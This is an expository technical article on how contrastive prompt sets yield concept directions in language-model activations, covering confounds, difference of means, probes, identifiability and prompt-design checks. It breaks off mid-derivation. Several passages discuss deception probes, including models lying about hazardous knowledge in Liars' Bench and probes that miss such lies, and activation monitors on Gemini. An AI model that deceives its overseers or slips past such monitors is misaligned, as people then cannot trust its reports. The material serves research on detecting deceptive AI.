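# Checking that contrastive prompt sets isolate one concept in language model activations

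## Contrastive prompt sets and what it means to isolate a concept

A contrastive prompt set is a collection of texts in two groups that ideally differ in only one concept, called the target concept. The texts in one group have the concept, and those in the other lack it or have its opposite. Researchers run a language model on both groups and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They then compare the two groups' activations to get a concept direction, a vector that they take to represent the concept inside the model. If the texts in one group also happen to be longer, the vector may partly reflect length, and researchers can't detect this from the calculation alone.

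### Activations and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so each vector is a running total of the layers' contributions, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream to predict the next token. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. GPT-2-XL, one of the models Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, has 1.5 billion parameters, and each of its activations has 1,600 numbers.

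Most work on concept directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores a concept as a straight line through its activation space, so that an activation further along the line has more of the concept. This seems to fit some concepts better than others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) cites truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as concepts for which others have found linear directions. After experiments on 36 behaviours, however, Braun suggests that one line is a poor approximation for some of them.

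A direction has three main uses. The simplest is reading, where the dot product of an activation and the direction gives a score for how much of the concept is present. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) did this with truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Picking the answer with the highest score gave 57 to 61% accuracy, averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, compared with 32% for picking the answer the model rated most probable.

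Steering runs the other way. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model is generating text,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and the output shifts towards the concept, or away from it if $\alpha$ is negative. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built directions in this way for 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, though not all of them steered reliably.

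Monitoring means reading a model's activations continuously while the model is in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini already computes these activations, so the check adds very little to the cost of running it, whereas having a second model of similar size read every conversation could double that cost. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses directions to detect when a model is lying. A mislabelled direction does practical harm here, because a detector that responds to something other than lying will miss lies.

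### The recipe on a small example

To find a direction for deception, a researcher might write pairs of texts. In the first pair, the statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" follows an instruction to speak honestly in one text and an instruction to deceive in the other. A second pair does the same with a statement about boiling water. Al Zami and colleagues note that instruction pairs like these are the standard training data for deception probes. The researcher chooses the exact wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) points out that, for directions representing a model's sense of being tested, "a prompt that announces an evaluation" describes a whole family of prompts, and the method has no rule for choosing one.

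The researcher then runs the model on each text and chooses which activations to use. Every token has an activation at every layer, so there are thousands of candidates. Zou and colleagues use the last token by default when the target is a concept, while Al Zami and colleagues average over all the tokens of the reply. Researchers often choose layers near the middle of the model.

Say that the researcher reads the last token at a middle layer, and pretend that an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. With invented values:

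| Statement | Told to deceive | Told to be honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Boiling water | (6, 12) | (2, 8) | (4, 4) |

The concept direction is the average of the two differences, (4, 3). To score a new text, the researcher scales the direction to length one, which gives (0.8, 0.6), and takes its dot product with the text's activation. A text with activation (5, 5) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

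For $N$ pairs, with $a(x)$ the activation for text $x$ at the chosen layer and token, and plus and minus signs marking the two groups,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i^-), \qquad s(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

This is the difference of means. Averaging the differences pair by pair gives exactly the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's. Pairing is useful because it balances the groups. In the table, changing the statement moves the second number far more than changing the instruction does, but most of that movement cancels because each statement occurs once in each group.

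Topic still affects the scores, even though it drops out of the direction. The deceptive Eiffel Tower text scores 5.8 and the honest boiling-water text scores 6.4, so this direction ranks an honest text above a deceptive one purely because of its topic.

### Three versions from 2023, and the trained probe

Turner and colleagues ran a model on a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. When they added a multiple of the difference to the activations for another prompt, "I hate you because", the model continued it with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. These results show that two prompts can be enough to steer a model, but the vector also includes any unrelated differences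 between them, since there are no other pairs to average them out.

Zou and colleagues used more texts, typically 5 to 128, and replaced the average with the first principal component of the pair differences. This is the direction along which the differences vary most, which may not be the direction they share. The differences in the table, (4, 2) and (4, 4), vary only in their second number, so their first component is (0, 1), which misses the shift of 4 that both pairs have in common. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, there is no variance and the component is undefined, while the mean recovers the vector perfectly. For behaviours such as lying, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every second difference before computing the component. The vectors are then (4, 2) and (−4, −4), the common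 shift becomes the main source of variation, and the component is (0.8, 0.6) again. With more than two pairs, the component and the mean can differ because the component gives extra weight to pairs with large differences. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a software framework for steering that checks which group scores higher on average and flips the vector if it is the wrong one.

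In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) later averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise left by a single pair. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the assistant consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question but end in different answer letters, and the researchers read the activation at that letter. They chose the layer by steering with each one in turn and keeping the most effective, which was layer 13 or one next to it in the 7-billion-parameter model.

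A direction can also come from a trained probe, a small classifier, most often a logistic regression, that finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot a(x) + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. The weights serve as the direction, but the weights that best separate two groups need not point from one mean to the other. In the table, the first number alone separates the groups (5 and 6 against 1 and 2), so a closely fitted probe would put nearly all its weight there and ignore the second number, which also varies with topic. That makes it the better classifier of these four texts, but if deception moves activations by (4, 3), the probe has the wrong direction for deception. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this weakness of logistic regression, which can arise even without a confound in the data, and reports that difference-of-means directions classified true and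 false statements about as accurately while having more causal influence on the model's output.

### Confounds, and three claims that need separate evidence

A confound is any attribute other than the target concept that also differs between the two groups. In the deception pairs above, the instruction is an obvious confound, because it differs between the texts while the statement about the Eiffel Tower is true in both. A direction built from these pairs might represent deceiving, being told to deceive, or just the words of the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in deception probes of this kind. The probes detected that the model was working under a deceptive prompt, but could not distinguish successful deception from failed deception.

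Researchers use pairs to remove confounds, but the difference within a pair isolates a behaviour only if the pair shares everything else. Descriptions of the method can make isolation sound automatic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) says that taking differences on paired data "cancels whatever the pair shares, isolating the behaviour", but only the cancelling is close to plain arithmetic. The closely matched pairs of Panickssery and colleagues differ in the answer letter as well as the behaviour, and the researchers saw the activations separate into "A" and "B" clusters in every dataset. The letter cancels out of the average only if the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B". The researchers therefore also looked for separation by behaviour, which appeared about a third of the way up the layers.

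When someone says that a prompt set isolates a concept, they may be making any of three claims. The first is that the texts differ only in that concept. The second is that the direction responds only to that concept, so scores don't change when some other attribute does. The third is that the model uses the direction, so changing the activations along it would change the model's output.

None of these guarantees the others. Texts can differ in some stray attribute and still give a clean direction, if the activations at the chosen layer don't encode that attribute. Texts can also be balanced on an attribute and still give a direction that overlaps with it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, built directions for whether a restaurant review praises the service, using data in which praise for the food was equally common in reviews that praised the service and reviews that didn't.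 The model's directions for service and food still lay close together (a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means identical), so a difference-of-means score for service moved somewhat when only the opinion of the food changed.

Later layers may not use a direction even if it tracks only one concept. Klein states that he measured what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it. Zou and colleagues likewise treat reading activity as evidence of correlation only, and say that showing a cause requires stimulating or suppressing the activity and observing the output. Successful steering, however, does not show that a direction isolates one concept. When Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour, some 22 to 33 others typically changed too.

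### The usual evidence: accuracy on held-out texts

The number most often reported for a concept direction is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every text that has the concept is paired with every text that lacks it, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the text with the concept scores higher. In the example, the deceptive texts score 5.8 and 12, and the honest ones score 1.4 and 6.4. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and an exactly reversed ranking gives 0.

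Researchers normally measure how well a direction separates texts using held-out texts that were not used to build it. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so with perhaps a few dozen pairs, some direction will nearly always separate the texts that produced it. Success on new texts makes it unlikely that the separation is due to chance. It does not rule out confounds, because the held-out texts usually come from the same template and share the same confounds.

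Deception probes can separate honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly in one study and do worse than guessing in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and tested on other cases of strategic deception. It also cites an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, from a different study of prompted deception. Al Zami and colleagues discuss a still lower figure from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers by four models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier testing showed that it does know. There, a probe trained on instruction pairs, using activations from layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it gives the honest answer the higher deception score in 88% of comparisons. Classifying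 replies only by whether they deny knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe is usable as a detector either. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer has a good AUROC on these lies, but it detects none of them when its threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

### Borrowing from psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Intelligence and anxiety are constructs, which can't be measured directly as height can, so a test score is only an indicator of them. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that interpreting such a score requires its own evidence, and they called what that evidence supports construct validity. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske divided part of this evidence into two kinds. Convergent evidence shows that a measure responds to what it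 should. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires different measurements of one construct to agree more than measurements of separate constructs do. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure doesn't respond to what it shouldn't. Klein applies this to concept directions with a refinement. Scores for two related concepts may correlate, since good restaurants tend to have both good food and good service, but the service score should not depend on the food when the service is held fixed. He treats passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for calling a direction a measure of its concept.

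A high held-out AUROC is convergent evidence, but discriminant evidence takes more work. Researchers have looked for it in several ways. Mathematical results establish what a contrast between two groups can identify in principle. Checks on the prompts, made before reading any activations, test whether the texts differ only in the concept. Crossed experiments, which include every combination of concept and suspected confound, test whether the direction responds only to the concept, as do edits that change one attribute of a text and keep the rest. Repeating the measurement with other wordings, or with directions built to contain no information about the concept, also helps answer this question, as does testing on texts unlike the original pairs. Steering tests whether the direction can change the model's output, and what else changes with it.

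## What theory says a contrast can identify

A prompt set identifies a concept direction if an unlimited supply of similar prompts would determine the direction exactly. More prompts reduce noise in the estimate, but if the set doesn't identify the direction, they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong one. A toy model with one target concept and one confound is enough to show this.

### One concept and one confound

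Say the target concept is deception, and the deceptive texts in a prompt set also tend to be more formal than the honest ones. Let $T$ be 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, and let $N$ be 1 for a formal text and 0 for an informal one. Deception adds a vector $a$ to the activation, and formality adds a vector $b$:

$$x = Ta + Nb + \text{noise}.$$

Half the texts are deceptive. In each half, $T$ and $N$ agree in a share $\rho$ of the texts, so at $\rho = 0.9$ formal wording occurs in 90% of the deceptive texts and 10% of the honest ones. The noise averages out, which leaves a mean activation of $a + \rho b$ for the deceptive texts and $(1-\rho)b$ for the honest ones. The difference of means is therefore

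$$v = a + (2\rho - 1)b.$$

For example, let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal (at right angles), with lengths 1 and 1.5, so that formality changes the activation more than deception does. At $\rho = 0.9$ the direction is $v = a + 0.8b$. A text's score is the dot product of its activation with $v$, ignoring noise. We don't divide by the length of $v$, since that would rescale every score equally. Deception adds $a \cdot v = 1$ to the score, and formality adds $b \cdot v = 0.8 \times 1.5^2 = 1.8$. The table gives the scores for this prompt set and four others.

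| Prompt set | Honest, informal | Honest, formal | Deceptive, informal | Deceptive, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9, orthogonal | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| ρ = 0.7, orthogonal | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| ρ = 1, orthogonal | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| ρ = 0.5, orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ = 0.5, cosine 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

At $\rho = 0.9$, on new texts with the same mix, 90% of the deceptive texts score 2.8, higher than every honest text. The other 10% score 1, which is higher than the informal honest texts but lower than the formal ones. The AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. But making a text formal raises its score 1.8 times as much as making it deceptive, so on the conflict cases (informal deceptive texts and formal honest texts), every deceptive text scores below every honest one and the AUROC is 0.

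With these vectors, the collapse on conflict cases happens only when $\rho$ is above about 0.72, where formality starts to move the score further than deception does. At $\rho = 0.7$ the AUROC is 1 on both similar texts and conflict cases, even though rewriting an honest text in formal language moves its score nine tenths of the way to that of a lie. Klein makes the same point with a score equal to the target plus a fraction of the confound. If the fraction is below one, this score ranks texts exactly as well as the target alone.

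At $\rho = 1$, every deceptive text is formal and every honest text is informal. The direction is $a + b$, and its AUROC on similar texts is 1. Adding pairs reduces the noise but doesn't remove $b$, because each new pair varies formality too. A better method can't separate $a$ from $b$ either, because the activations determine only their sum. A model in which deception had no effect on the activations and formality produced the whole shift would give the same data.

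At $\rho = 0.9$, a researcher who has labelled formality can still recover $a$ by taking the difference of means between deceptive and honest texts among the formal ones only. This comparison uses few honest texts, because only 50 in a set of 1,000 are both honest and formal.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a real case close to $\rho = 1$. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). A vector meant to capture good reasoning, built by comparing the contradiction items a model gets right with those it gets wrong, mostly captures a preference for one label over the other. This is because the model has nearly always output "contradiction" on the items it gets right and "entailment" on those it gets wrong. Using the first principal component instead of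 the mean didn't avoid the problem, and steering with that component cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

### A confound in the data, or an overlap in the model

At $\rho = 0.5$ formality is equally common in both groups, so $b$ cancels and the difference of means is exactly $a$. Matched pairs give the same result if the two texts in each pair are both formal or both informal. With $a$ and $b$ orthogonal, formality then no longer affects the score.

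However, a model may not store two concepts at right angles. Suppose that the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is 0.6. Then $a \cdot b$ = 1 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and formality still adds 0.9 to the score although the prompts are perfectly balanced. The four scores are the same as those the orthogonal vectors gave at $\rho = 0.7$, so a researcher can't tell from the scores alone which fault is present.

For any $\rho$ and any angle, the effect of the confound on the score, relative to that of the target, is

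$$\frac{b\cdot v}{a\cdot v} = \frac{a\cdot b + (2\rho-1)\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + (2\rho-1)\,a\cdot b}.$$

In the numerator, $a \cdot b$ comes from the overlap inside the model and $(2\rho-1)\lVert b\rVert^2$ comes from the confound in the data. Balancing the prompts removes only the data term. To remove the overlap term, the researcher has to change how the score is computed from the activation, for example by subtracting from $a$ its component along $b$. In the example this leaves $a - 0.4b$, which gives formality a score of 0. The signal is weaker, though, because the new direction, scaled to length one, gives deception a score of 0.8 instead of 1 against the same noise. The researcher also needs an estimate of $b$, which usually means labelling formality.

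The best vector for detecting a concept is generally different from the best vector for inducing it. In the toy model, adding $a$ to an activation adds only deception, whatever the angle between $a$ and $b$. The corrected direction $a - 0.4b$ is good for detecting deception, but adding it would also remove some formality.

Klein simulated the same model with 256-dimensional activations and vectors of length 1. With orthogonal vectors, the relative effect of the confound grew from about 0 at $\rho = 0.5$ to about 0.75 at $\rho = 0.9$, close to the 0.8 that the formula gives. With balanced data, the effect grew by 0.83 to 0.87 as he increased the overlap, but the AUROC of the standard methods changed by at most 0.03, so held-out accuracy is nearly useless for detecting overlap.

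Klein's trained probes also inherited the overlap, but how much a probe inherits depends on the noise. Training on balanced data pushes a logistic regression to ignore formality, because formality makes the scores less predictable. When the noise is low, the regression can find something like $a - 0.4b$ without any labels for formality. When the noise is high, that correction hurts the predictions more than it helps. On Klein's real restaurant reviews, where the target was much easier to read than in the simulation, the logistic probes inherited much less of the overlap.

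In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound in a toy experiment on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They drew about 90% of the training examples from one topic and built each steering vector by subtracting the mean over all the concepts from the mean for the target concept. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, compared with 0.77 between $v$ and $b$ in the worked example at $\rho = 0.9$. Their steering score, which ranges from 0 to 2 and combines the strength of the concept, fluency and how well the reply follows the instruction, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix of topics to 0.306 with the skewed one. Subtracting the component along the known topic direction raised it to 0.583.

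They also reached 0.543 without topic labels. Their method keeps the directions along which the target's examples spread out more than the other concepts' examples do, and discards the rest. It assumes that the unwanted attribute also varies among the other concepts instead of relying on labels, so it would not remove a confound that occurred only with the target.

### Counterfactual pairs

The toy model assumes that a concept has a vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out what this would mean and what kind of contrast would reveal it. They treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, and define it through counterfactual pairs of output words. For example, the pairs "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen", define a male-to-female concept. Two concepts are causally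 separable if they can vary independently. Male-to-female and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both languages at once.

A transformer scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its last activation with a vector for that word. This gives every concept two directions. The first is the difference between the word vectors in a counterfactual pair, if that difference points the same way for all pairs. Park and colleagues prove that the dot product of the activation with this direction is proportional to the log-odds of one word in a pair over the other, so the direction works as a probe. Unlike a trained probe, it does not pick up other concepts that happen to occur with the one being measured. If the French texts were mostly about men,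 a probe trained to detect French could also pick up maleness, but the difference between "king" and "roi" would not.

The second direction comes from pairs of prompts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two prompts must differ in the probability the model assigns to the target concept, but not in the probabilities it assigns to any separable concept. If the activation differences for all such pairs point the same way, adding a vector in that direction raises the probability of the target concept without changing those of the separable concepts.

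These correspond to the reading and steering vectors in the toy model. A concept's steering direction has to be orthogonal to the reading directions of other concepts, but it can overlap with their steering directions. Contrastive prompt sets are meant to find the steering direction, but Park and colleagues say suitable prompts are difficult to find in practice. In their experiments on LLaMA-2, they compute the direction from word pairs instead.

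That computation needs an inner product, a rule for taking dot products and measuring angles, under which separable concepts are orthogonal. Training doesn't determine this rule, because multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the last activations by its inverse transpose would leave the model's predictions unchanged but alter the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues choose a rule based on the covariance of the word vectors, and acknowledge that a family of rules would meet their conditions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the problem, describing the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as equivalent.

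The overlap between two vectors also depends on the inner product. The cosine of 0.6 between $a$ and $b$ uses the ordinary dot product. Another inner product would make them orthogonal, and scoring with it would have the same effect as subtracting $0.4b$. A low cosine between two concept directions is weak evidence that the model represents the concepts separately, unless there is some reason to use that inner product.

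The word-pair definition also covers few concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it requires binary concepts that a single token can express, and no single token expresses truthfulness. A pair can also stand for several concepts, so even a well-formed pair doesn't show which one a researcher has found.

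### Pairs that vary several concepts

Prompts that vary only one thing are hard to write, but Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that messier pairs can still identify a concept under some conditions. In their example, a product description changes from "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three of the five attributes change, and the method receives no information about which ones.

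A small network trained to compress and reconstruct the activation difference for each pair recovers, with enough data, the concept changes up to an invertible linear map. This property is called linear identifiability. The result assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, that the concepts that vary have linearly independent vectors, and that no fixed linear relation holds among the changes in those concepts across all the pairs.

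Linear identifiability is not enough for steering. In the toy model, it identifies the plane containing $a$ and $b$, but not $a$ and $b$ themselves. The network might return $a + b$ and $a - b$, which reconstruct every difference perfectly, but each changes both deception and formality. In general, each vector found this way may change every concept that varies in the data. To undo the mixing, a researcher would need pairs that vary a single concept, which are hard to get.

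Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring the network to represent each difference with as few concepts as possible. A network that has learned $b$ needs only that vector to represent a pair that differs only in formality, whereas one that has learned $a + b$ and $a - b$ needs both. The representation that uses the fewest concepts on average over many pairs consists of the true vectors, up to order and scale.

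This works only if, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged together change every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. The first condition can hold even if each pair changes all the concepts except one, but it fails if two concepts always change together, which is the $\rho = 1$ case again. Since the order of the vectors is unknown, the researcher still has to work out which one is deception, for instance by steering with each.

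The method was tested on last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B by measuring how closely the learned dimensions correlated with concept labels. The correlation was 0.90 with word pairs that involved two correlated concepts and changed at most one of them. A linear probe trained with labels reached 0.77, and GemmaScope, a large sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions), reached 0.58.

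On more realistic data the ranking reversed. The correlation was 0.62 for refusal and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with 0.90 and 1.00 for the labelled probe. A probe that had learned a confound perfectly matched with the label would also score 1.00, so that score doesn't show that the probe isolated sycophancy.

### What the model's output can't identify

A direction can also be judged by its effect when added to the model's activations, regardless of what the prompts vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why this can't single out one direction. Adding a small vector $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the model's next-token scores by approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) records how sensitive each token's score is to each number in the activation. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies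 $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$ has the same effect on the scores as $v$, to the same approximation.

The direction can't be identified from the output alone. The result doesn't make the difference of means ambiguous, because the researcher computes that from the activations, where $v$ and $v + v_0$ differ. But even if adding $v$ makes the model more formal, it doesn't follow that $v$ is the model's formality direction.

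It is less clear how much freedom this leaves in a real model. The matrix $J$ has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, but only a few thousand columns, so there may be no direction that it maps exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But they measured how activations vary, not how the output responds, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown the two to coincide. They also used 200 prompts, and 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions in any model.

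In their main experiment, they added random vectors orthogonal to $v$ and found that classifiers of traits such as politeness gave nearly the same ratings, differing by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. But the model's outputs did change. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the extra vector shifted the next-token scores by 40.9, almost as much as the original steering did (43.7). The experiment therefore shows that many vectors get similar ratings from a trait classifier. This is weaker than the theorem's claim, but it's a practical concern for anyone who validates a direction with such a classifier.

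### Consistency without labels

The difference of means relies on labels to average a balanced confound away. Contrast-consistent search, introduced by Burns and colleagues, tries to find what a model knows without any labels for truth. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". After subtracting each group's average, to remove the effect of the ending itself, it trains a probe $p$ to minimise

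$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalizes it for assigning one half to each. The idea was that a model's representation of truth would satisfy both conditions and few other features would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both conditions. For example, $h$ could be whether the question contains the letter z. If a probe outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h$ for the "No" text, the two outputs add up to one and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe detects only the letter z. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. It shows that for any probe and any property, another probe detects that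 property instead and has the same loss, under a slightly corrected version of the loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but, as Farquhar and colleagues note, not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them. Their experiments tested whether training does find them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance (50%). Across 50 random starts, a substantial number of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two other label-free methods, clustering and the first principal component of the pair differences, also found the word rather than the sentiment.

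The words were random and therefore unrelated to sentiment ($\rho = 0.5$ in the toy model), so a difference of means using sentiment labels would have averaged them away. Without labels, balance doesn't help, because a method will tend to find whatever stands out most in the activations. In a less artificial version, the inserted sentence was "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times, so the effect depends on how prominent the distraction is.

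### Where real prompts break the assumptions

Real prompts have many confounds, not just the one in the toy model. Each adds its own $(2\rho - 1)b$ to the direction, so small imbalances can accumulate. Twenty attributes that each agree with the target in only 60% of texts, with orthogonal vectors as long as $a$, would together contribute a vector 0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.89 times as long as $a$. Some of this imbalance arises by chance and shrinks as the prompt set grows. With 50 unpaired texts in each group, the frequency of an attribute that half of all texts have will typically differ by about 10 percentage points between the groups.

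The effects may also not be additive. If deception changes activations differently in formal and informal texts, the activation contains an extra term $TNc$, and a balanced prompt set gives $a + c/2$. This matches neither the direction for informal texts ($a$) nor the one for formal texts ($a + c$), and it would change if the mix of texts changed. Balancing the prompts can't fix this, because deception has no single direction that applies to both kinds of text.

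*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that counterfactual pairs don't extend naturally to features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite. A researcher can still compare texts that mention the bridge with texts that don't, but must choose what replaces the bridge in the other texts, and a different replacement may give a different direction.

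In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) derive a reason why activations might be linear in concepts. They assume that hidden concepts generate text and that a model has learned to predict the next token perfectly. Under some technical conditions, the last-layer activation is then approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts, given the text so far. They use this result to explain why the difference between the activations for two texts that differ in one concept gives a direction for that concept.

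The approximation holds only if the text determines nearly all the concepts, and a short prompt doesn't. If a review praises the food and never mentions the service, a good predictor will still predict that the service was probably good. Editing only the food would then also change the model's prediction about the service. On this account, some of the overlap between concepts comes from accurate inference, so better editing won't remove it.

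Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues prove their results for the last layer, where the activation directly determines the next token. Joshi and colleagues used that layer in their main experiments because the linear assumption has better theoretical support there. Most researchers take concept directions from the middle layers, where these proofs don't directly apply.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the concept and the confound can vary separately. In the deception pairs described earlier, $\rho$ is 1 for the instruction to deceive, and adding more statements about Paris or boiling water will not change that. To separate deception from the instruction, a researcher needs texts in which the model received the instruction but answered honestly, or deceived someone without receiving it.

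## Checks on the prompts before any activation is read

Many confounds are visible in the prompts, so a researcher can look for them before running the model. Anyone who reads the deception pairs side by side will notice that the instruction changes in every pair. Reading the prompts can't reveal how a model represents deception, but it takes little effort and can catch faults that would remain in a larger prompt set.

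### Five ways to write the two groups

The simplest pairs come from a template in which one word changes. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) made 100 pairs for each concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and read the activation at the last token. The two texts match in topic, grammar and length, but the last token is the word "happy" or "sad". The residual stream at that token starts from the word's embedding, so the difference between the groups includes the difference between the two words' embeddings. Averaging doesn't remove this part because every pair uses the same two words. Using many words for happiness and reading a token after the emotion word would reduce the problem.

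In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) avoid naming the word by asking the model to guess it from clues. For example, "money, finance, teller, account" points to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" points to "treasury". For comparison, they built vectors from the stored word vectors alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts that normally lead to "treasury" or another source word, a judge scored the shift towards the target word at 0.66 out of 2 for the clue vectors and 0.21 for the word vectors. The word vector alone evidently steers poorly, but a direction built from one-word swaps could still contain it.

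Researchers can also ask a language model to rewrite a text to add the concept. The wording is then more natural and varies from pair to pair, but the rewrite may also change things other than the concept. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) had a model add two sentences of personal background to real requests for advice. This raised the score for self-disclosure by 0.84 standard deviations, but it also lowered the score for density of requests by 0.78, because the added words contained no new requests.

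Another approach puts opposed system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) in front of the same text. The deception pairs do this with a statement about the Eiffel Tower, which leaves the instruction as a confound. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, instead had the model answer the same 20 questions under opposed instructions, such as to be impolite or polite. They used five wordings of each instruction and averaged the activations over the answer. These answers can show the trait, but they may also differ in length, vocabulary and quality. Varying the wording helps average out the effect of particular phrases, but every answer in a group still follows an instruction to show the same trait.

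Stories give the writer the most freedom. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for a concept and one for its opposite. They did this in five languages and ten genres, producing 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 pairs. This method balances language, genre and setup, but not plot. If stories about deception end badly more often than stories about honesty, the direction will partly reflect bad endings, however many stories there are.

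Finally, two conditions can share one neutral baseline. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", and the same sentence with "rejected from" in place of "accepted into", against the neutral prompt "I just received an email about my PhD program today". The paper describes each pair as differing "in exactly one dimension", valence (how good or bad the news is). This is nearly true of the accepted and rejected prompts, but the neutral prompt also leaves out "dream", mentions an email and reports no outcome.

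### The opposite is part of the concept

Suppose that hearing any outcome adds a vector $o$ to the activation, that good news adds $g$ as well, and that bad news adds $-g$. Measured from the neutral prompt, the possible contrasts are

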